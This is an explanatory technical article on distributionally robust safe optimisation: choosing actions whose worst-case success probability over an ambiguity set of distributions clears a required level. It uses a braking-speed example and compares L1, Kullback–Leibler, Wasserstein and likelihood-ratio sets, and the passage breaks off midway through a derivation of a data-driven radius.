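# Distributionally robust safe optimisation: choosing actions that clear a safety threshold in the worst case

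## What does it mean for an action to be safe in the worst case?

Distributionally robust safe optimisation is a family of methods for choosing an action when success depends on conditions that the decision-maker cannot control and whose probabilities nobody knows exactly. For example, a manufacturer settles the dimensions of a part before knowing how customers will use it, and a grid operator schedules power plants before knowing how hard the wind will blow. Past records give some idea of how likely the various conditions are, but they may be short or out of date. The decision-maker therefore considers all the probability distributions that still look plausible, rather than a single estimate. She works out how often the action would succeed under the least favourable of them, and accepts the action only if that frequency clears a required level. The methods come from operations research,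 statistics and control theory, and since 2020 machine learning researchers have extended them to systems whose behaviour they can learn only from expensive trials.

### From a single outcome to a worst-case probability

The formulation has two kinds of variable. The decision-maker controls the *action* x and must fix it in advance. The *environmental parameter* w also affects the outcome, but it varies at random once the system is in use. *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation* (Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2021) takes this distinction from manufacturing. During development, engineers can set both variables, for instance by testing a prototype at a chosen temperature. Once the product ships, x stays fixed and w changes from one use to the next.

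A function g(x, w) measures how well action x performs in environment w, and the outcome counts as a success if g(x, w) exceeds a *performance threshold* h. This criterion ignores the severity of a failure, so a car that stops one centimetre too late and a car that never brakes count equally as failures. A designer who cares how bad a failure is needs another constraint with its own threshold.

Suppose for a moment that w follows a known distribution p over finitely many environments. The success probability of x is then the total probability of the environments in which x succeeds:

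P(success) = Σ_w 1[g(x, w) > h] · p(w)

The indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Under a *chance constraint*, the probability that the condition holds must exceed a *required level* α. With α = 0.9, the designer tolerates failure in fewer than one use in ten.

For example, a driver must pick one of three speed settings before reaching a stretch of road whose surface she cannot see. Here x is the speed setting, w is the state of the road, g(x, w) is the gap left in front of the vehicle after an emergency stop, and h is the smallest acceptable gap. The *reference distribution* is the best available guess at the distribution of w, and in this example it comes from past road records.

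| | Dry | Damp | Wet | Icy | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| Fast | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | 0.85 |
| Medium | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails | 0.95 |
| Slow | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 1.00 |

The required level is 0.9, and the driver wants the fastest setting that meets it. The fast setting does not, but medium and slow both do, so the driver chooses medium.

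That choice depends entirely on the road records. Inatsu and colleagues point out that when an estimated distribution replaces the true one, estimation error means the success probability is no longer a valid measure of robustness. The distribution can also be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization*, mention recommender systems whose users change over time and robots whose simulators only approximate the physical world. Optimising adds to the problem, an effect that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace through several literatures under names such as the optimiser's curse and overfitting. In the braking example, a search for the fastest admissible speed tends to end at a setting that barely meets the threshold, where a small error is enough to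 turn a pass into a fail.

The medium setting's success probability is 0.95, which is 0.05 above the required level. If three percentage points of probability move from dry to icy, it drops to 0.92 and the setting still passes. If five points move, it drops to exactly 0.90, which no longer exceeds the required level. One hard winter might raise the probability of ice to 0.12, which would reduce the medium setting's success probability to 0.88. A shift from dry to wet would not affect the medium setting, and the slow setting's success probability stays at 1.00 however the probabilities shift.

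The remedy is to replace the single distribution with an *ambiguity set* A, which holds every distribution that the decision-maker treats as possible. A common construction puts the reference distribution p₀ at the centre and admits everything within a *radius* r of it:

A = { p : d(p, p₀) ≤ r }

where d is some measure of distance between distributions. The *worst-case success probability* of an action is the lowest success probability that any member of the set gives it:

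G(x) = inf_{p ∈ A} Σ_w 1[g(x, w) > h] · p(w)

(The infimum, "inf", is the greatest lower bound; here it amounts to the minimum.) The *distributionally robust chance constraint* requires G(x) to exceed α. If the true distribution lies anywhere in A, the true success probability is at least G(x), so it also exceeds α. The decision-maker therefore doesn't need to know which distribution in A is the true one. If the true distribution lies outside A, the constraint gives no guarantee.

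The least favourable distribution depends on the action. It shifts probability towards wet or icy roads for the fast setting, but only towards ice for the medium setting. The medium setting therefore passes exactly when the probability of ice is below 0.10 under every distribution in A.

Engineers use G(x) in two ways. Inatsu and colleagues look for the whole set of actions with G(x) > α. They argue that a manufacturer with a full list can serve customers with different conditions of use, or can pick the cheapest item. *Bayesian Optimization for Distributionally Robust Chance-constrained Problem* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2022) searches directly for the best safe action. It maximises F(x), the lowest expected value of an objective over the ambiguity set, subject to G(x) > α. In the braking example the objective is speed, which does not depend on the road, so F(x) is the speed of the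 setting.

### Three decision rules compared

The distributionally robust rule has two older alternatives. One is the ordinary chance constraint under the reference distribution. The other, used in classical robust optimisation, requires the action to succeed for every possible w, regardless of how likely each w is.

| Rule | An action passes if | Settings that pass in the braking example |
|---|---|---|
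| Chance constraint under one distribution | its success probability under p₀ exceeds α | medium and slow |
| Success in every environment | g(x, w) > h for every possible w | slow |
| Distributionally robust chance constraint | G(x) > α | slow always; medium if every distribution in A keeps ice below 0.10 |

The ordinary chance constraint and the requirement of success in every environment are both limiting cases of the distributionally robust rule. When the radius is zero, A contains only p₀, so G(x) is the ordinary success probability and the rule is the ordinary chance constraint. At the other extreme, A contains every distribution over the possible environments. If an action fails in even one environment, A includes the distribution that puts all its probability there, so G(x) = 0. If the action fails in none, G(x) = 1. The requirement G(x) > α then means success in every environment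 for any α between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 50 per cent is as strict as one of 99.9 per cent. Increasing the radius can only add distributions to A, so G(x) can only fall or stay the same, and the list of acceptable actions can lose members but not gain them.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the same two limits for optimisation problems in general, and specify that the problem reduces to the classical stochastic one when the set contains only the *true* distribution. This condition matters in practice because a set of radius zero around a wrong estimate reproduces the error of plugging in that estimate.

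A stricter rule would require an action to succeed in every environment. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe chance constraints as a compromise with that requirement, which "could be too costly or even impossible" to meet. Suppose the braking example had a fifth surface, a sheet of oil on which no setting stops in time. No action would then pass the stricter rule, however rare the oil, so the result would depend on whether somebody thought to include oil in the list. A distributionally robust rule with a moderate radius can still accept the slow setting, as long as no distribution in the set makes oil common. The robust rule can also be too cautious. If the true roads are drier than the records suggest, say with wet and icy together at 0.07, the fast setting would succeed 93 per cent of the time, and a driver who guards against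 ice would give up that speed unnecessarily.

How pessimistic the distributionally robust rule is depends on what the decision-maker knows. Nemirovski and Shapiro consider a case in which many independent disturbances, each between −1 and 1, add up to push a system towards failure. If the engineer knows only these ranges, she must allow for every disturbance taking its worst value with probability one, so the constraint becomes the fully worst-case one. With a hundred disturbances of equal unit weight, she needs a safety margin of 100. If she also knows that each disturbance averages zero, she can expect them to mostly cancel out. By Nemirovski and Shapiro's formula, a margin of √(2 ln 100) × √100, or about 30, then keeps the failure probability at or below 1 per cent under every distribution that fits these facts. This smaller margin depends on independence, because disturbances that all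 rise and fall together can average zero and still hit their worst values at once.

One can also take a worst case over distributions without a threshold. Kirschner and colleagues maximise the worst-case *expected* reward, which they call a "middle ground" between the average under one distribution and the worst single environment. With an expected reward, a large gain on dry roads can offset a crash on ice. A constraint on G(x) prevents that trade-off, which is why the safety requirement is stated as a probability.

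### Two probabilities that must stay apart

A certificate for an action usually carries two probabilities. The required level α is set over the random environment, for example as the share of drives on which the vehicle must stop in time. The *confidence* 1−δ is the probability that the certificate itself is right, since the data or the model behind it could be misleading.

Suppose the true probability of ice is 0.12 and the road records cover 20 independent days. The chance that none of those days was icy is 0.88 to the power of 20, or about 8 per cent. A driver whose records show no ice estimates its probability at zero and concludes that the medium setting always succeeds, when it actually succeeds 88 per cent of the time. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 would not have helped her, because her estimated success probability of 1.00 exceeds both thresholds. The error comes from the records, and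 δ is the allowance for errors of that kind. When a certificate is invalid, α gives no lower bound on the true success probability, which might be slightly or far below the required level.

Both probabilities appear in the main accuracy theorem of Inatsu and colleagues' 2022 paper, which concerns an algorithm that learns g from noisy trials. With probability at least 1−δ, if the algorithm stops and returns an action, that action satisfies G(x) > α − 2ξ, where ξ is a small *slack* that the user chooses. Here δ covers only uncertainty about the system, and the ambiguity set is taken as given. In a further theorem, they build the set from observed environments and state the guarantee for the true distribution. The probability then drops to 1−2δ, because the guarantee has to allow for uncertainty about both the system and the environment.

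An older technique, the scenario approach, draws sample environments from the distribution and requires the action to succeed in all of them. Increasing confidence can take far fewer extra samples than increasing reliability. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a bound, due to Calafiore and Campi, on how many samples suffice. For a convex problem with 200 decision variables, an allowed failure probability of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the bound gives 285,063 samples. Reducing δ to 0.000001 raises this to only about 287,000, whereas halving the allowed failure probability instead raises it to about 625,000.

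### A short history

Kuhn and colleagues trace the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are not, to the economists Keynes and Knight in 1921. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a thought experiment in which many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. Kuhn and colleagues cite such findings in support of the worst-case criterion. The findings are good evidence that people dislike ambiguity, but perhaps a weak reason to use the criterion to set a braking speed. For a safety requirement, the better argument is the one above, that G(x) bounds the true success probability from below whenever the true distribution lies in the set.

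Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) studied how much stock to buy when demand is uncertain. Scarf assumed only the mean and variance of demand and maximised the lowest expected profit over all distributions that share them. Rahimian and Mehrotra call him "arguably the first" to take this approach. At about the same time, Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) introduced a framework for planning over time under uncertainty, with an industrial example. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) gave a definition that is still useful, in which a chance-constrained programme permits violations of a constraint up to specified probability limits.

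Researchers combined the two ideas in the 2000s. El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry in 2003, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui in 2006, studied quantiles and constraints that must hold with high probability across all distributions with known bounds on their moments (quantities such as the mean and variance). Nemirovski and Shapiro studied the same kind of requirement as *ambiguous* chance constraints. However, Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a set defined by moments always includes some distributions that ample data would rule out. From 2013 researchers turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, whose radius can shrink as data accumulate.

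All this work assumed that g was available as an explicit formula, but for many systems the only way to find g(x, w) is to run a costly experiment or simulation. In 2020 Kirschner and colleagues extended distributional robustness to this setting, using a statistical model of the unknown function (a Gaussian process) to decide which trial to run next. They cited distribution shift, a known problem in AI safety, as one of their reasons. Nguyen and colleagues independently developed a related method in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Quadrature Optimization* (2020). Both methods maximised a worst-case expected value. A year later, Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi used the success probability G(x) instead, aiming to find every action that clears the required level. The 2022 paper by Inatsu and colleagues then combined that constraint with an objective to maximise.

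## How far can the success probability fall within the ambiguity set?

For a fixed action x and known g, the environments split into a success region S, where g(x, w) > h, and a failure region F, which contains the rest. The *reference failure probability* f is the total probability that the reference distribution gives to F. For the medium speed setting in the braking example, F contains only icy roads and f = 0.05. The worst-case failure probability is 1 − G(x).

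We can find the worst-case success probability by imagining an adversary who knows the action and picks a distribution from the ambiguity set to put as much probability as possible into F. The distance d determines how hard this is. A full solution proves an upper bound on the probability that any distribution in the set can put into F, and gives either a distribution that reaches this bound or distributions that come arbitrarily close to it.

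### Limits on the total shift

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, Σ_w |p(w) − p₀(w)|. Both distributions sum to one, so the gains equal the losses, and within a radius r the gains come to at most r/2. The failure region therefore cannot gain more than r/2. The adversary reaches that limit by taking r/2 from environments where the action succeeds and giving it to one where it fails. If at least one environment fails, then

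G(x) = max(0, p₀(S) − r/2)

and if none fails, G(x) = 1. With r = 0.15 the medium setting drops from 0.95 to 0.875, and the fast setting from 0.85 to 0.775. The slow setting stays at 1.

Many papers instead use the *total variation distance*, which is half the L1 distance, so the radius is the most probability that can be moved. The two conventions are easy to confuse, and misreading 0.15 as a total variation radius would give the medium setting a worst-case success probability of 0.80.

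Kuhn and colleagues solve the same problem for losses of any size, not only for success and failure. In their solution, the adversary moves the permitted share of probability from the least harmful outcomes to the most harmful outcome possible, even if the reference distribution gives that outcome zero probability.

### Limits on the relative change

A second kind of set limits the factor by which any probability may grow. It contains every distribution p with p(E) ≤ M · p₀(E) for all events E. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, call the smallest such M the *relative variation distance*. It is the largest likelihood ratio between the two distributions, and it equals 1, not 0, when they are identical. Failure can grow at most M-fold, so

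G(x) = max(0, 1 − M·f)

The adversary multiplies the probability of every failing environment by M and scales the others down so that the total stays at 1. With M = 1.5, the probability of ice rises from 0.05 to 0.075, so the medium setting's G(x) is 0.925.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ_w p(w) ln(p(w)/p₀(w)), limits an average of the logarithms of these ratios rather than their maximum. It looks harder to handle, but the problem shrinks to one with two outcomes. Suppose the adversary has settled on a total failure probability q. Among all distributions with that total, the divergence is smallest for the one that keeps the relative proportions within F and within S as they were. Any other change inside the two regions uses up part of the radius without adding to failure. The adversary therefore scales all of F by one factor and all of S by another, and the divergence becomes

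q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

The worst-case failure probability is the largest q for which this expression is at most r. The equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it in a few steps by trying values between f and 1.

By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least half the square of the L1 distance. A radius of 0.15²/2 = 0.01125 is therefore comparable with the L1 example, since every distribution within that divergence lies within an L1 distance of 0.15. At that radius the solution for the medium setting is q ≈ 0.086, so G(x) ≈ 0.914. The worst-case probabilities are 0.577 for dry roads, 0.241 for damp, 0.096 for wet and 0.086 for ice. This G(x) cannot be lower than the L1 figure of 0.875, because the Kullback–Leibler set lies inside the L1 set. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping p and p₀ in its definition would give G(x) ≈ 0.910 at the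 same radius.

The reduction to two outcomes also works for other *φ-divergences*, which are distances that average a convex function of the ratio p/p₀. For the chi-squared distance, Σ_w (p(w) − p₀(w))²/p₀(w), it gives a worst-case failure probability of f + √(r·f·(1 − f)), capped at 1.

### A bound that needs no search over distributions

Duality turns the adversary's search over distributions into a search over a single number. Kuhn and colleagues give the dual problem for the expected value of a general loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, their Kullback–Leibler formula becomes

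1 − G(x) = inf_{λ>0} { λr + λ ln(1 + f·(e^{1/λ} − 1)) }

Every positive λ gives a valid upper bound on the failure probability, and the best λ gives the exact value. For the medium setting, λ = 1 gives a bound of 0.094, so G(x) is at least 0.906, which is enough for a required level of 0.9. The best choice, λ ≈ 1.73, lowers the bound to 0.086. An engineer who knows the λ used in someone else's calculation can verify the bound on a pocket calculator.

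Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, a text for energy engineers, argues that the worst-case distribution is usually of no interest, since the decision-maker only needs the decision. For a safety requirement it seems worth examining, because it shows what kind of change in the distribution the bound allows for. Suppose the performance g follows a normal distribution whose mean lies 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, so that f is again 0.05. With r = 0.01125, the worst-case distribution scales up the density in the failure region, which raises the failure probability to 8.6 per cent. Shifting the whole distribution towards the threshold raises it less. Kuhn and colleagues show that such a shift is the worst case for the *expected value* of a linear loss, and that a radius r allows a shift of √(2r) standard deviations. Here that is 0.15 standard deviations,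 which would raise the failure probability to about 6.7 per cent. The worst-case density, however, jumps by a factor of about 1.8 exactly at the point where the action starts to fail. Few physical quantities behave like that, so an engineer who is confident that the density is smooth has reason to regard the bound as cautious.

### Limits on how far probability travels

The distances so far ignore how similar two environments are, so turning a dry day into an icy one counts the same as turning a wet day into an icy one. The Wasserstein distance increases with how far probability is moved. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes the radius as a budget for transport, and the set contains every distribution that can be produced from the reference distribution within that budget.

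They reproduce a closed form for the worst case, due to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt, for a reference distribution made up of N equally weighted records. The adversary proceeds greedily:

1. Sort the records by their distance to the failure region. Records already inside it have distance zero and cost nothing.
2. Move the nearest safe record to the closest failing point, then the next nearest, and so on, until the total distance reaches the budget r·N.
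3. If the budget runs out partway through a record, move only the fraction of its probability that the remainder pays for.

Suppose the braking figures come from 20 days of records, with 12 dry days, 5 damp, 2 wet and 1 icy, and adjacent road states are one unit apart. A radius of 0.06 then allows 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 units of movement in total. The icy day already counts as a failure. Moving one wet day to ice uses 1 unit, and the remaining 0.2 is enough to move a fifth of the other wet day. The worst-case failure probability for the medium setting is therefore 2.2/20 = 0.11, so G(x) = 0.89.

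*On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2022) gives an equivalent way to check a required level without computing G(x). Take the share 1 − α of the records that lie nearest to the failure region, add up their distances, and divide by N. The result is the smallest average distance, over all N records, that the adversary must move the data to make the action fail at exactly the allowed rate. If it is larger than the radius, the adversary cannot move the data that far and the action passes. In the paper, an action also passes when the two are equal, because a success probability of exactly α is allowed. With α = 0.9, the medium setting's two nearest records have distances 0 and 1, so the result is (0 + 1)/20 = 0.05. This is less than the radius of 0.06, so the setting fails.

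This test gives credit for clearance. Take two actions that each fail on one recorded day in 20. One of them only just succeeds on several other days, and the other succeeds easily on all of them. L1, likelihood-ratio and Kullback–Leibler sets assign both actions the same G(x), because those sets use only f. A Wasserstein set gives the second action the higher value. The dual formula makes the same point:

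1 − G(x) = inf_{λ≥0} { λr + E₀[max(0, 1 − λ·dist(w, F))] }

where E₀ is the average under the reference distribution and dist(w, F) is the distance from w to the failure region. The sharp line between success and failure becomes a ramp of width 1/λ, so an environment just outside F counts as a partial failure. For the medium setting the best value is λ = 1, which gives 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, as before.

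The credit is only as meaningful as the distance used to calculate it, and placing the four road states one unit apart was arbitrary. If the step from wet to icy counted as two units, because ice is much more slippery, the budget of 1.2 would be enough to move only 0.6 of a day from wet to icy. The worst-case failure probability would then be 0.08, and the medium setting would pass with G(x) = 0.92.

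The type-∞ variant of the Wasserstein distance limits how far each piece of probability may move, rather than the average distance moved. It suits measurement errors of limited size. The worst-case failure probability is then the reference probability of lying within the radius r of the failure region. For the medium setting, G(x) stays at 0.95 until the radius reaches one unit, at which point every wet day can turn icy and G(x) falls to 0.85. Kuhn and colleagues also cover the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which lets each record move by up to r and also lets a share r of the probability go anywhere, so the worst-case failure probability rises by a further r.

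### Why the verdict depends on the distance

| Ambiguity set | Medium, G(x) | Fast, G(x) | Does medium exceed 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution only | 0.95 | 0.85 | yes |
| L1, radius 0.15 | 0.875 | 0.775 | no |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.01125 | 0.914 | 0.794 | yes |
| Likelihood ratio, M = 1.5 | 0.925 | 0.775 | yes |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.79 | no |

Changing the radius of any of these sets can reverse the verdict on the medium setting. It would pass with an L1 radius below 0.10, for instance, or a Wasserstein radius below 0.05. The sets also differ in ways that no change of radius removes. An L1 set allows a rare event to gain as much probability as a common one, so the probability of ice can rise from 0.05 to 0.125. A likelihood-ratio set lets an event's probability grow only in proportion to its original value, which makes it the most lenient of the four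 towards the medium setting, whose failures are rare. For the fast setting, which starts with three times the failure probability, the likelihood-ratio set is as strict as the L1 set.

The likelihood-ratio set is not small in general. With M = 1.5, the probability of dry roads may fall from 0.60 to 0.40, which takes the distribution far outside the L1 ball of radius 0.15. The set tightly limits only the probabilities of rare events. Which distance is most cautious therefore depends on the action.

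The sets differ most over outcomes that the reference distribution rules out. Suppose the 20 days of records had been 12 dry, 5 damp, 3 wet and none icy, so that f = 0 for the medium setting. A likelihood-ratio set then gives G(x) = 1 however large M is, because any multiple of zero is zero. A Kullback–Leibler set also gives 1 at every radius, because the divergence is infinite if p gives ice any probability. The L1 set of radius 0.15 gives 0.925, and the Wasserstein set of radius 0.06 gives 0.94. Chen and colleagues consider this exclusion of unrecorded outcomes a serious drawback of φ-divergences when data are few or w has many components, because the records are then unlikely to contain every value that can occur. They mention that Jiang and Guan address it by replacing the raw records with a smoothed density that spreads some probability around each of them. The L1 set avoids the problem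 only if p may give probability to outcomes that have none under the reference distribution. Some authors don't allow this, and their restricted set would also give the medium setting 1.

A sensible choice of set depends on how the reference distribution might be wrong. If some of the records could come from a different road, an L1 set describes the error well. If the instruments are imprecise, or conditions drift gradually, a Wasserstein set describes it better. If the engineer trusts her list of outcomes but not their exact frequencies, a likelihood-ratio or Kullback–Leibler set is adequate. The next section explains how to set the radius from data.

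### When only the mean and variance are known

A set can also do without a reference distribution. Suppose the engineer knows the mean and standard deviation of the performance g and nothing else about its distribution. Let the mean lie k standard deviations above the threshold h. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality then gives

1 − G(x) = 1/(1 + k²)

The adversary reaches this value with a two-outcome distribution that has the required mean and variance. One outcome has probability 1/(1 + k²) and lies at the threshold, where the action just fails. The other has the remaining probability and lies 1/k standard deviations above the mean.

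Suppose the gap left after an emergency stop averages 5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the gap must exceed 1 metre. Then k = 4, and the failure probability could be as high as 1/17, or 5.9 per cent. If the gap followed a normal distribution, the failure probability would be about 3 in 100,000.

Solving for k gives the margin that a required level α demands, √(α/(1 − α)) standard deviations.

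| Required level α | Margin if only mean and variance are known | Margin for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.95 | 4.36 | 1.645 |
| 0.99 | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 3.09 |

Raising the required probability from 0.95 to 0.999 multiplies the first margin by about seven but less than doubles the second. At high levels, the mean–variance set can therefore rule out actions that would meet the requirement under almost any realistic distribution. The 4.36 figure comes from an odd distribution in which 5 per cent of stops end exactly at the minimum gap and all the others end at the same larger gap.

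The bound extends to several uncertain quantities. If g is a linear function of them, only the mean and standard deviation of g matter, and the formula above applies unchanged. More generally, when the failure region is convex and closed, Kuhn and colleagues give the worst-case failure probability as 1/(1 + Δ²), where Δ is the distance from the mean to the failure region after rescaling the quantities so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. If the mean lies in the failure region, Δ = 0 and the worst-case failure probability is 1, although there may not be a single distribution that attains it. A distribution can come as close to certain failure as desired by having nearly all its probability at the mean and the tiny remainder far enough away to keep the variance right.

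In practice the mean and variance are estimates too. The *Gelbrich distance* measures the combined error in both. For a single quantity it is √((μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)²), where μ̂ and σ̂ are the estimated mean and standard deviation. If the true values lie within distance r of the estimates, the required margin grows from kσ̂ to kσ̂ + r√(1 + k²). In the stopping example with α = 0.95, an error of up to 0.2 metres raises the margin from 4.36 to 5.25 metres.

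The extra caution also limits how bad failures can be on average, which a chance constraint normally does not do. Over a mean–variance set, the worst-case quantile of a linear loss equals the worst-case *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. If the mean clears the margin for α = 0.95, the average gap over the worst 5 per cent of stops is therefore also at least the minimum.

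### Replacing the worst case with a stricter ordinary constraint

For sets in which G(x) depends only on f, the engineer can keep the chance constraint under the reference distribution and tighten its allowed failure probability to the *perturbed risk level*. This is the largest reference failure probability that keeps the failure probability at or below 1 − α under every distribution in the set. Heinlein and colleagues define it over all events at once, so it holds for every action and the engineer has to compute it only once. Chen and colleagues credit Hu and Hong with the result for Kullback–Leibler sets, and Wei describes the same simplification for φ-divergences generally.

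In the braking example, the allowed failure probability is 0.1. The perturbed risk level is 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.067 for the likelihood-ratio set, about 0.061 for the Kullback–Leibler set and 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025 for the L1 set. The medium setting has a reference failure probability of 0.05, so it passes for the first two sets and fails for the third, as the table shows. The Wasserstein set has no perturbed risk level, because the worst-case failure probability also depends on where the safe records lie. In the records without ice, an action with f = 0 still had a worst-case failure probability of 0.06.

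At a risk level of 0.1, the differences between the sets are moderate. Safety requirements often allow far less risk, so Heinlein and colleagues examined a level of 0.01. They took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2, as an engineer might obtain by resampling a small dataset. For each distance, they searched for the normal reference distribution that covers all 25 with the smallest radius, then computed the perturbed risk level.

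| Distance | Standard deviation of the reference | Radius needed | Perturbed risk level for allowed failure 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.03 | 2.05 | 0.0049 |
| Chi-squared | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Hellinger | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Total variation | 1.59 | 0.24 | 0 |

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the two densities. A perturbed risk level of 0 means that the action must never fail under the reference distribution. If that distribution is normal, usually no action is acceptable, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every interval.

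The reason is easiest to see for total variation. A radius of 0.24 lets the adversary move 24 percentage points of probability into any event, so no event with a positive probability can be held to 1 per cent. The Hellinger distance fails in much the same way, because raising an event from almost nothing to 1 per cent uses up only a small part of the radius. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, raising a rare event from f to 1 − α costs roughly (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/f). The first factor is tiny when the allowed failure probability is tiny, so the adversary can afford an enormous ratio. The perturbed risk level is then approximately

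(1 − α) · e^{−1 − r/(1−α)}

which for r = 0.19 and 1 − α = 0.01 is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The reported 0 is thus a rounded figure, but an engineer can hardly show that something fails less than once in roughly 50 billion uses. For the chi-squared distance the level shrinks more slowly, roughly as (1 − α)²/r. Only the likelihood ratio keeps a constant proportion, (1 − α)/M, however small the allowed failure probability becomes. In this comparison it gave the highest perturbed risk level whenever the allowed failure probability was below about 0.4, though all the other distances overtake it once the allowed failure probability is large enough.

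The table somewhat exaggerates the likelihood ratio's advantage, because each level applies under a different reference distribution and the one for the likelihood ratio is the widest. It is fairer to compare the physical requirements that the levels imply. Suppose the action fails when w exceeds some limit. To satisfy the constraint, that limit must be at least about 5.4 with the likelihood-ratio set, 6.1 with the chi-squared set and 10.5 with the Kullback–Leibler set. No finite limit is enough with the other two. The likelihood ratio still has the lowest limit, but its advantage over chi-squared is 0.7 units rather than the factor of 16 that the perturbed levels suggest.

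Heinlein and colleagues also tested the likelihood-ratio bound in a simulated control problem. Their controller planned its moves using 1,000 disturbances sampled from a uniform distribution, as in the scenario approach. The actual disturbances came only from the corners of the permitted square, where they had four times the uniform density, so M = 4. Over 800 repetitions, each with 40,000 simulated trajectories, the predicted distribution of failure rates had the right shape and lay slightly above the observed one. The bound was therefore fairly tight here, but the researchers had chosen the disturbances as an estimated worst case, and milder ones would have left a larger gap.

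In exchange for this good behaviour at small risks, the likelihood-ratio set makes two strong assumptions. The first is that nothing unforeseen can happen, since an outcome with zero reference probability keeps zero probability throughout the set. The second is that no distribution in the set has heavier tails than the reference. If the reference is normal with a standard deviation of 1.9 and the truth is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the likelihood ratio grows without limit far from the mean, and no finite M covers the truth. For two normal distributions with σ < σ̂, the exact value is

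M = (σ̂/σ) · exp( (μ̂ − μ)² / (2(σ̂² − σ²)) )

M is very sensitive when the two standard deviations are close. The reference distribution in the comparison had mean 0.15 and standard deviation 2.03. Covering a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, which is at the corner of the stated range, would have required an M of about 20 and reduced the perturbed risk level to 0.0005. The 25 distributions cannot have included that one, because an M of 2.05 was enough for all of them. However, the engineer can choose the reference distribution, and one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.15 would cover every normal distribution in the range with an M of about 2.5. It is therefore safer to start from a reference distribution that is deliberately too wide, provided that the engineer can say how wide the true one might be.

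## How is the ambiguity set chosen, and does it contain the truth?

So far the radius has been a given number, and the verdict on the medium speed setting changed with it. To justify a radius, the decision-maker has to ask why the reference distribution might be wrong. One possible reason is that the frequencies in a limited number of records differ by chance from the long-run ones. A set that allows for this error is a *confidence region*, which contains the distribution that produced the records with probability 1−δ over the draw of those records. Another reason is that the action will be taken under different conditions from those in the records, because the climate, the road or the customers have changed. How much change to allow for is a judgement about the future that the records alone cannot settle.

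More records reduce the allowance needed for sampling error, but not the allowance for change. If r₁ covers the sampling error and r₂ covers the change, an L1 set of radius r₁ + r₂ around the recorded frequencies contains the distribution that the action will face. In the braking example, the medium setting passes only if r₁ + r₂ is below 0.10. A driver who thinks next winter could differ from the recorded ones by 0.06 must get r₁ below 0.04, which takes about 7,000 independent days by the sharper bound below. If she thinks next winter could differ by 0.10, the medium setting fails however many records she has.

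Micheli, Balta and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context*, consider two settings. In the general setting, someone supplies the set's centre and radius at each step, for example from a weather or price forecast, and the true distribution may change over time. In the data-driven setting, the algorithm builds the set from past observations, and they assume the true distribution stays the same.

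The 2022 experiments of Inatsu and colleagues show how a supplied ambiguity set can fail to contain the true distribution. They set the L1 radius to 0.15 by hand, with 50 possible environments. In one experiment the reference distribution is uniform, but w is drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions centred at −5 and 5. If the stated spread of 10 is a variance, the mixture is about 0.24 from the uniform distribution, so it lies outside the set, and further draws cannot help because the reference stays uniform. Their comparison of algorithms is unaffected, since they score each algorithm on the robust problem as posed. But anyone who took G(x) as a bound on the true success probability could be wrong. If an action fails in exactly the environments to which the uniform distribution gives too little probability, its true failure probability is about 0.12 above its reference value, while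 the set allows for an increase of only 0.075.

### A radius from recorded frequencies

Inatsu and colleagues also derive a radius from data, for a finite set Ω of environments. The reference distribution p̂ consists of the frequencies in t independent draws from the true distribution p. The derivation has four steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its mean. For a single environment it gives P(|p̂(w) − p(w)| ≥ λ) ≤ 2e^(−2tλ²).
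2. The radius should be valid for all |Ω| environments and at every t, so they divide δ among these cases and allow each environment a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²|Ω|) at time t. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the total comes to δ.
3. Setting the bound in step 1 equal to this allowance gives λ = √( ln(|Ω|π²t²/(3δ)) / (2t) ).
4. The L1 distance is the sum of |Ω| errors, each at most λ, so the radius is

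r_t = |Ω| · √( ln(|Ω|π²t²/(3δ)) / (2t) )

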